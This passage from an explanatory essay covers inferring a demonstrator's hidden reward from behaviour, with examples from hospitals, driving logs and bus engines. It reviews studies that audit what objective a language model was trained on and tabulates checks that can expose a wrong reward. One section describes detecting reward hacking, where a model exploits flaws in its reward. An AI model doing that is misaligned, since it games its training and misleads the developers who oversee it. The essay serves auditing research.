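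More records from the same hospital would show the same two percentages, so the false reward would keep predicting well. But if better care reduced the share of older patients at high risk to 20%, doctors would treat 74% of all older patients, while the model would still predict 26%.

A driving log has the same weakness. If it doesn't record a child standing near the kerb, a driver who slows down for the child may seem to dislike that street.

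### Language models as demonstrators

A trained language model can also be the demonstrator. Its developer may have trained it with a reward model that outsiders can't see, and an auditor might want to infer that reward from the model's responses. To test whether this is possible, researchers train a model on a reward they know, infer a reward from its behaviour, and compare the two.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then inferred a reward for each by fitting a linear function of a language model's internal representation to score non-toxic text above toxic text. On 500 test sentences, the inferred rewards identified toxicity with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

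Both rewards were slightly more accurate than the classifier used to train the models. A perfect copy of the original reward would have repeated the classifier's mistakes, so accuracy here doesn't measure how well that reward was recovered. The paper also doesn't make clear how many of the sentences used for inference came from the trained models and how many from a labelled collection of comments. An analyst can learn about toxicity from labelled comments without learning anything about a particular model's objective.

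The researchers then retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. The table shows the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts, averaged over 15 seeds for the trained models.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the classifier | Trained on the inferred reward | Trained on a reward inferred from a poorly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
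| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The 70M result is encouraging, although the difference between the classifier and the inferred reward is within the variation between seeds. The 410M result provides little evidence either way, because even the true reward hardly reduced toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward function after each of 60 training passes. Eight of the reward functions for the 70M model classified text about equally well but gave very different scores, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The researchers see this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations of human preferences, but it is a problem for an auditor trying to find out what one particular model was trained to do.

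### Measuring the auditor's uncertainty

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They use a pair of responses to each prompt, one from the model before toxicity training and one from the model after it. The probability that the later response is the preferred one is

σ(αθ · (φ(later) − φ(earlier)))

where φ is a list of numbers from the model's internal representation, θ holds the reward weights and α is a fixed scale. The method starts with a broad distribution over θ and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

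The inferred reward scored the later response higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a helpfulness reward in place of the toxicity classifier, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Many responses from the untrained models were already non-toxic, so even the true reward would misrank some of the toxicity pairs.

Retraining Llama-3.2-1B on the first-round reward produced broken text such as "Edit. And", a problem that these scores could miss. Such text avoids toxic words by saying almost nothing. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, on average over five runs. In a separate comparison, a single-round fit predicted slightly more pairs correctly than the five-round version, 76.0% against 75.2%. If that fit resembled the first-round reward, accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the broken text.

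Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a much narrower distribution over rewards. They measure its volume by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which fell from −196 to −897 between the two versions. But Llama-3.2-1B's representation has 2,048 numbers, and if the reward has one weight for each, a drop of 701 means the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%. A distribution can also narrow around the wrong reward if the chosen features leave out what the model was trained on.

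The uncertainty estimates are more useful for detecting unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts, the variance of the reward distinguished the affected outputs from normal ones far better than a toxicity classifier did. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. This is largely to be expected, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared feature values, which is much the same as a distance.

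### Comparing a model with its earlier self

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate neural network to identify the trained model's response among several from the earlier model. With enough data, the network's score for a response approaches log π_trained − log π_earlier, plus a constant for each prompt. If the developer maximised a reward with a penalty on departures from the earlier model, and training reached the optimum, this difference equals the developer's reward divided by the penalty's weight, again up to a constant for each prompt. An analyst of a driver's log can't make this comparison, because there is no copy of the driver from before the driver acquired their aims.

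Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the inferred and true rewards in all their configurations. Models retrained on the inferred reward were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with win rates within two percentage points of 50%.

The retraining result follows almost automatically from the method, because training the earlier model on this log-ratio, with the matching penalty, reproduces the trained model whatever its developer wanted. The test can therefore show that the network learned the ratio badly, but not that the ratio differs from the developer's reward. For instance, if training stopped early, the ratio would reflect how far the model had got, and retraining would still reproduce that partly trained model.

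The researchers also split the inferred reward into features and look for those that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. They report detecting hacked outputs with more than 90% precision. The method could help an auditor even if the overall reward is inexact, but the auditor needs examples of the fault in advance.

### Which checks can expose a wrong reward?

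When the true reward is unknown, an analyst can check a learned reward in four main ways. A wrong reward is hard to detect when it predicts the recorded behaviour well.

| Check | Can it expose such a reward? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out choices | No | The logarithm of the observed policy passes |
| Predicting behaviour after a real policy change | Yes, if the change affects the part that is wrong | The demonstrator's aims may change too |
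| Agreement with stated aims | Sometimes | People may describe their aims wrongly |
| Stability across reward classes | Only if the classes disagree | All of them may share a false assumption |

The second check is more informative for some changes than for others. As in the coupon example, every reward that fits the old records gives the same prediction after a known rise in the price of bus engines, so a correct forecast doesn't show which reward is right. Longer bus routes are a better test because they make mileage build up faster, which changes the transition law. The log-policy reward would predict no change in how often the manager replaces an engine of a given mileage. An analyst should also make the forecast before seeing the new choices, since a later forecast could be fitted to them.

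Stated aims are useful because they come from outside the choice data. A bus company can compare an estimated replacement cost with its invoices, and a developer can compare an inferred reward with the one used in training. General aims are harder to use. A hospital's statement that it treats patients fairly would cast doubt on the false reward in the blood-thinner example, but it wouldn't identify bleeding risk as the missing variable.

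Fitting several reward classes can reveal ambiguity, as the eight Pythia rewards did, but not bleeding risk. A linear model, a decision tree and a neural network would all reproduce the 26% and 74% from the same incomplete records.

Neither the airline study nor the three language-model studies report a forecast of how the demonstrator would behave after a real change in its environment. Geng and colleagues changed the number of competitors only in a calculation, and the language-model researchers retrained models on the same kind of task. To test such a forecast, an airline researcher may have to wait years for a suitable merger or new regulation. An auditor with access to a language model could do it in an afternoon by forecasting how the model will act when a tool starts returning different results, then letting the model use the tool.
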